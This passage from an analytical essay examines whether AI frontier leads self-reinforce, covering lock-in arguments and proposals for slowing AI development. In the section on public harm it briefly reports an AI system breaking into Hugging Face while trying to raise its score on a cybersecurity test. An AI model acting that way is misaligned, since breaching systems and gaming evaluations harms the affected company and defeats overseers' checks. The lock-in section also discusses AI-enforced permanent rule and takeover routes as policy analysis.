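Followers can also match older frontier models with much less compute. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched GPT-5's score in April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI estimates that it used about a seventh of the training compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that would explain only a 2.2-fold reduction over that period. Copying from the leaders could explain the rest, but so could an error in the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

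On the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which, the differences look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives these scores for March 2026:

| Company | Arena score | Expected share of votes against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 49% |
| Google | 1,494 | 49% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 47% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 42% |
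| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 39% |

The last column comes from the chess formula used for such ratings, 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the difference in scores. Voters would still prefer DeepSeek's answer to Anthropic's about two times in five. But all six models probably answer many of the voters' questions well, which would hide differences between them on harder work.

### A stable group with changing ranks

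The lead in revenue has changed much more slowly than first place on the index. OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 until 2026, when Anthropic overtook it.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. The two companies' growth rates imply that the ratio was about the same in the second quarter, although the difference in dollars grew from about $5 billion to $7 billion. The ratio matters more for a feedback loop in which companies use revenue to buy compute.

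The lead in users has lasted longest. ChatGPT is still the most popular chatbot four years after its launch, even though OpenAI has repeatedly lost the lead in capability and has now lost the lead in sales. This fits the evidence that habit keeps people with a familiar product, but OpenAI's many users haven't been enough to protect its other leads. Google's AI sales are harder to compare, because its income from Gemini is spread across search, cloud computing and office software.

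OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each led the index more than once, and by November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores. A stable group whose members keep changing places could be a sign of feedback that favors the whole group. Investors fund all the leading companies, researchers move between them, and each copies what works for the others. This helps every member, so it can keep the group ahead of outsiders without determining which company leads.

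A high cost of entry would produce the same pattern without any feedback. If competing at the frontier costs tens of billions of dollars, only a few companies will do it, whatever happened in earlier years. Seeing whether a well-funded newcomer with no previous users or revenue can catch up would help to separate the two explanations.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, comes closest. Its Grok 4 matched o3's score in July 2025, less than three months after o3's release, so money bought a place near the front in about two years. It wasn't an efficient purchase. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, which scored three points higher a month later.

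xAI has had more trouble staying there. Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9 in April 2026, a level that GPT-5 had passed eight months earlier. If the leaders benefit from feedback that a newcomer lacks, this is what one would expect to see. But it is a single company and a beta version, and voters on the Arena had ranked xAI second only a month before.

### Leads that outsiders can't see

All these comparisons cover only models that companies have released or let others test. Edwards and Emberson (2026) warn in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models, so the true gap between closed and open models is probably larger than the measured one.

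Unreleased models can also hide which of the leading developers is ahead. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the public lead between those dates, when OpenAI had already had some version of o3 for more than three months. Google's 16-day lead may therefore have been due to release dates, though Google could equally have had a better unreleased model of its own.

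The record of public models is least reliable for the loop that matters most in the faster scenarios, in which AI speeds up AI research. If a real company kept its best systems to itself, as the fictional OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, it could pull far ahead of its rivals while its public models stayed only a few weeks ahead of theirs.

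## Can a self-reinforcing path be interrupted?

Betamax lost its lead within about three years, and no AI model since GPT-4 has led for as long as four months. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI could make later leads much harder to undo. He thinks the constant upheaval of past centuries is weak evidence against this, because a process can be unpredictable for a long time and still settle, as a roulette ball does.

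### How AI could remove the usual causes of change

Plans to control the future have usually failed for a handful of reasons, and MacAskill describes a development that could remove each of them:

| What has upset such plans | What could remove it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital minds, or a cure for ageing |
| The next generation has other values | People design AI systems, and perhaps children, to share theirs |
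| People change their minds | Technology that lets them fix their own beliefs |
| New inventions shift power | Nothing important is left to invent |
| Rivals compete or invade | One dominant power, or weapons that strongly favour defence |

A dominant government that wanted its constitution to last could train an AGI to understand and enforce it, give that AGI control of police and military robots, and store copies in many places. The working copies might drift as they learned, so the government would regularly reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey its terms.

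*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers backed it. Error correction would keep the stored goals from changing. If individual AI systems still drifted at random, the institution could have several of them vote. With 11 systems that each have an independent 10% chance of error, a majority would err about 0.03% of the time.

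Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone would build it. They also assume that developers will learn how to give AI the goals they intend.

Space settlement could lock in the distribution of power without any such institution. If a star system is far easier to defend than to capture, whoever claims it first can keep it. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so settlers could claim star systems soon after an intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that such an explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three.

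### Lock-in escape velocity

A government wouldn't need the technology for permanent rule at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold power for 10 years. It uses those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone knows how to make a regime permanent.

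In this reinforcing loop, a government uses its power to gain more ways of keeping it. Whether the government can stay in power indefinitely depends on how fast its risk of losing power shrinks. If the risk stays at 10% per term, with each term lasting about 1,000 years, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten terms, but it will eventually fall. If the risk halves each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that it never falls is about 81%.

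MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future could be to shrink by only about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### Hanson's objections

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, criticises an earlier version of the argument from MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson objects that living forever doesn't keep anyone's values fixed. Cities and companies can outlive their founders by centuries, yet their values change, and software tends to decay even though its code can be copied perfectly.

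One reply is that a city can't bring back its founders to check what they wanted, whereas an AI institution could reload the original system. That deals with random drift, but not with a flaw that all the copies share. If a clever but mistaken argument persuades one of the 11 voting systems, it will probably persuade the other ten. The institution could forbid its AI systems to think about such arguments, but that would leave it poorly prepared for situations its founders had never imagined.

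Hanson also doubts that immortality leads to control of the world, since many immortal beings could keep competing. He thinks MacAskill's only serious route to a takeover is a single AI rapidly outgrowing everyone else, which he considers unlikely. The 2025 essay partly answers this objection by pointing to treaties and defensible star systems, neither of which requires a single ruler.

MacAskill still expects one country or alliance to become dominant, because accelerating growth would turn even a small lead into a decisive one. This argument is only as strong as the evidence that growth would accelerate and that rivals would be slow to copy the leader. Hanson's point that any ruler of Earth would meet competing aliens in about a billion years matters much less, because a billion years is long enough to justify MacAskill's concern.

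MacAskill wants institutions that can limit competition between countries and values, so that humanity has time to reflect before it commits itself. Hanson's most useful objection is that a central power strong enough to do this could itself impose one set of values, probably sooner than competition would. MacAskill acknowledges a version of this problem, the "lock-in paradox", in which preventing a worse lock-in may require locking in some institutions first. Anyone who designs a way to restrain AI development therefore has to consider who would control it and how others could remove it.

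### From public harm to regulation

Public anger is the brake that democracies already have. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, 2026) simulates how it might work. In the model, AI capabilities help to produce further capabilities, but they also cause harm. Harm creates public grievance, which leads to regulation that limits capabilities. Activists speed up this balancing loop, while companies with money at stake obstruct it. In a separate loop, better AI helps safety researchers. Every quantity is on a scale from 0 to 1, where a capability level of 1 means full AGI.

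A smaller version has just two stocks, capacity and a limiter such as regulation. These equations reproduce the behaviour that WillPetillo and colleagues describe:

change in capacity = a × (capacity − limiter)

change in limiter = b × (capacity − limiter)

In this model, a is the rate at which existing capacity produces more capacity, and b is the rate at which society adds new limits in response to the gap between capacity and the limiter. Suppose capacity starts at 1 and the limiter at 0, in arbitrary units, and a is 0.5 a year.

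| b | Ratio of b to a | Capacity after 10 years | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 148 | Exponential growth |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 23 | Slower exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | Growth in a straight line |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Levels off |

Only the ratio determines whether capacity levels off, but a delay raises the level at which it does. If the lawmakers in the last row wait two years and then respond just as strongly, capacity levels off at 5.4 instead of 2.

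WillPetillo and colleagues found that the path from an incident to a law has many steps, each with its own delay and loss. People have to hear about the incident, care about it and put pressure on politicians, who have to pass a law that somebody then enforces. If each of the five steps passes on 80% of the pressure, only 33% gets through. In the last row, b would fall from 1 to 0.33, the ratio would drop below 1, and capacity would never level off. They therefore think modest transparency laws could matter a lot if those laws help governments respond faster. Public overreaction could also make up for some of the loss.

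The full simulation can't show that any of this will happen. WillPetillo and colleagues revised its logic when the results looked implausible, so its output partly reflects what they already believed. They have not yet varied the parameters systematically to see which results persist. They also treat incidents as a steady flow, whereas real political pressure often follows a single shock.

Such a shock came in the summer of 2026, when an AI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Because no law required the pause, it happened without most of the steps in the model, and OpenAI could end it at any time.

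### Opposition to data centres

Local opposition has already stopped some AI infrastructure. According to Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, opponents blocked $18 billion of American data-centre projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. The energy news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

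These sums are large for a town council to turn away but small for the industry. The $18 billion is about 2% of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend, mostly on compute. A developer that loses one site can often build elsewhere, so the figures probably overstate the lasting loss of compute.

If opposition did slow the growth of compute across the whole industry, it could slow AI considerably. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete, so a length that had doubled every six months would double every twelve. But the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, the case in which a shortage of new data centres would slow AI least.

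Opponents of data centres originally had little to do with people who worry about losing control of AI. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun described how the two groups came together after the Hugging Face breach. Their alliance makes grievances more likely to lead to regulation, but that regulation may be aimed at the wrong targets. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn that a backlash could produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban would hold back hospitals and small firms that use AI, as well as the research that worries safety advocates.

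### Why a six-week delay may gain only three days

Anthropic has tried a more targeted way to slow development. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

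Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also nearly as long as the median lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index since early 2024. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project in which the median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

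The figures differ because six weeks is the delay to only one training run, and the rest of Anthropic's research continues during that time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they improve by about 13.5% in six weeks, so the January run will start with better methods than a November run would have had. By Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, that improvement adds about 0.8 points on the Epoch index. Better algorithms alone would therefore make up half of the roughly 1.6 points that the frontier gains in six weeks. New chips that arrive in the meantime could make up more.

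AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes for what could happen after a developer pauses. The developer might resume at its old rate, so that a six-week pause delays progress by six weeks. Or it might catch up with where it would have been, so that the pause causes no lasting delay. Lifland estimates that the developer would recover about 95% of the lost time, which is very close to the second extreme.

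Anthropic can also improve the models it already has. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. It also reports Anthropic's warning that limits on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. However, a delay to pretraining may sacrifice more progress now than it would have a year ago. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved rapidly since GPT-5.3.

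### Waiting before each round

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran such rules through the AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff:

| Measure | Modelled delay | Milestone |
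|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new frontier model | 126 days | Superintelligence |

The milestones aren't identical, but the contrast is clear. A company can make up for a single delay, but a waiting period recurs with every new model and lengthens each round of the loop. The wait doesn't stop the loop, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down so that safety work could keep up, and hoped to gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would gain much less time. Their estimates agree with Lifland's, but this adds little independent support because both come from the same family of models.

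AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests stronger versions. One would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Another would require them to use 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Both would need auditors inside the companies.

Nobody outside Anthropic can audit its current delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. Lying there would be legally risky, so the delay is probably real, but rivals can't rely on it when deciding whether to slow down too. When Anthropic temporarily changed its pace on earlier occasions, former OpenAI employee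 Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

The US may lose less of its AI lead over China by slowing down than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American progress slows, Chinese developers have less to copy. Holding back finished models for safety tests might leave the gap unchanged or even widen it. Limits on American compute would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it.

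### Making it easier to leave

Some rules weaken a company's hold on its customers without changing the pace of AI development. Of these, number portability has the longest record. Since November 2003, Americans have been able to keep their mobile number when they change networks. The economist Minjung Park found that prices then fell by about 1% for the plans with the fewest minutes and by almost 7% for those with the most. Sean Lyons compared countries and found that portability lowered prices and increased switching only where the transfer took no more than about five days.

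Rules requiring products to work together have had less visible effects. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Meta to let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp. When Meta opened WhatsApp to them in November 2025, only two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket, were ready to join, and users had to turn the feature on. Signal and Threema had declined over privacy concerns.

Since 2018, Britain has required its largest banks to share account data with other firms when a customer asks. By 2025, more than 13 million people and businesses used services that rely on this sharing. Many of them had added a budgeting or payment app while keeping their old bank, so open data helped new firms enter the market but did little to move accounts away from the large banks.

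Data portability for AI assistants would require fast transfers and a broad definition of the data that users may take with them. European law already lets people move personal data that they have provided to a company, but this right generally doesn't cover what the company has inferred from it. Someone could take years of conversations to a new chatbot but not the old one's inferences about their tastes. The new chatbot might be able to rebuild those inferences from the conversations, which would make portability more useful for AI than it was for older services. However, portability wouldn't reduce a company's lead in compute or research.

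### Acting before the evidence is in

A self-reinforcing path is usually easier to interrupt early, as in Arthur's model and RAND's simulations of self-improving AI. But at that stage, a loop that will lock in a path looks much like one that will fade. For example, Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for AI research is too uncertain to rule out either outcome.

An early rule that causes a smaller loss can be justified by a smaller chance of a dangerous loop. Suppose, as an invented example, that an early rule always works but causes a loss of 20 whether or not a dangerous loop exists. A late rule is needed only if the loop turns out to be real, but it then causes a loss of 30, and half the time it fails, which adds a loss of 100. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 80 if the loop is real and zero if it isn't. The early rule is better if the chance of a dangerous loop is above 25%.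 If the early rule causes a loss of only 2, that threshold falls to 2.5%.

Fist and colleagues look for less burdensome measures that would be worthwhile even if AI never automates its own research. They also want to avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse to concentrate power, which was Hanson's worry. Their recommendations include more transparency about automated research and technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they think the kind of slowdown they prefer will be impossible later without preparation now.

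Starting the slowdown itself early is harder to defend. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause before the critical period stops people from learning when that period will come, and might even leave them less time during it. The AI Futures Project also thinks extra time is worth more later, because AI will by then be both more dangerous and more useful for safety research. Governments could therefore prepare early the means to slow AI development but wait until late to use them, provided they can tell when to do so.

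Better data would help with that. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could feasibly publish, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

Some restrictions also slow progress more when the feedback loop is stronger. A rule that restricts researchers to nine-month-old models would barely slow a company's progress if new models add little to research, but would slow it a lot if each new model makes research much faster. A government could therefore adopt the rule before anyone had settled how strong the loop is, although auditors would still have to distinguish AI research from the company's other uses of its models.
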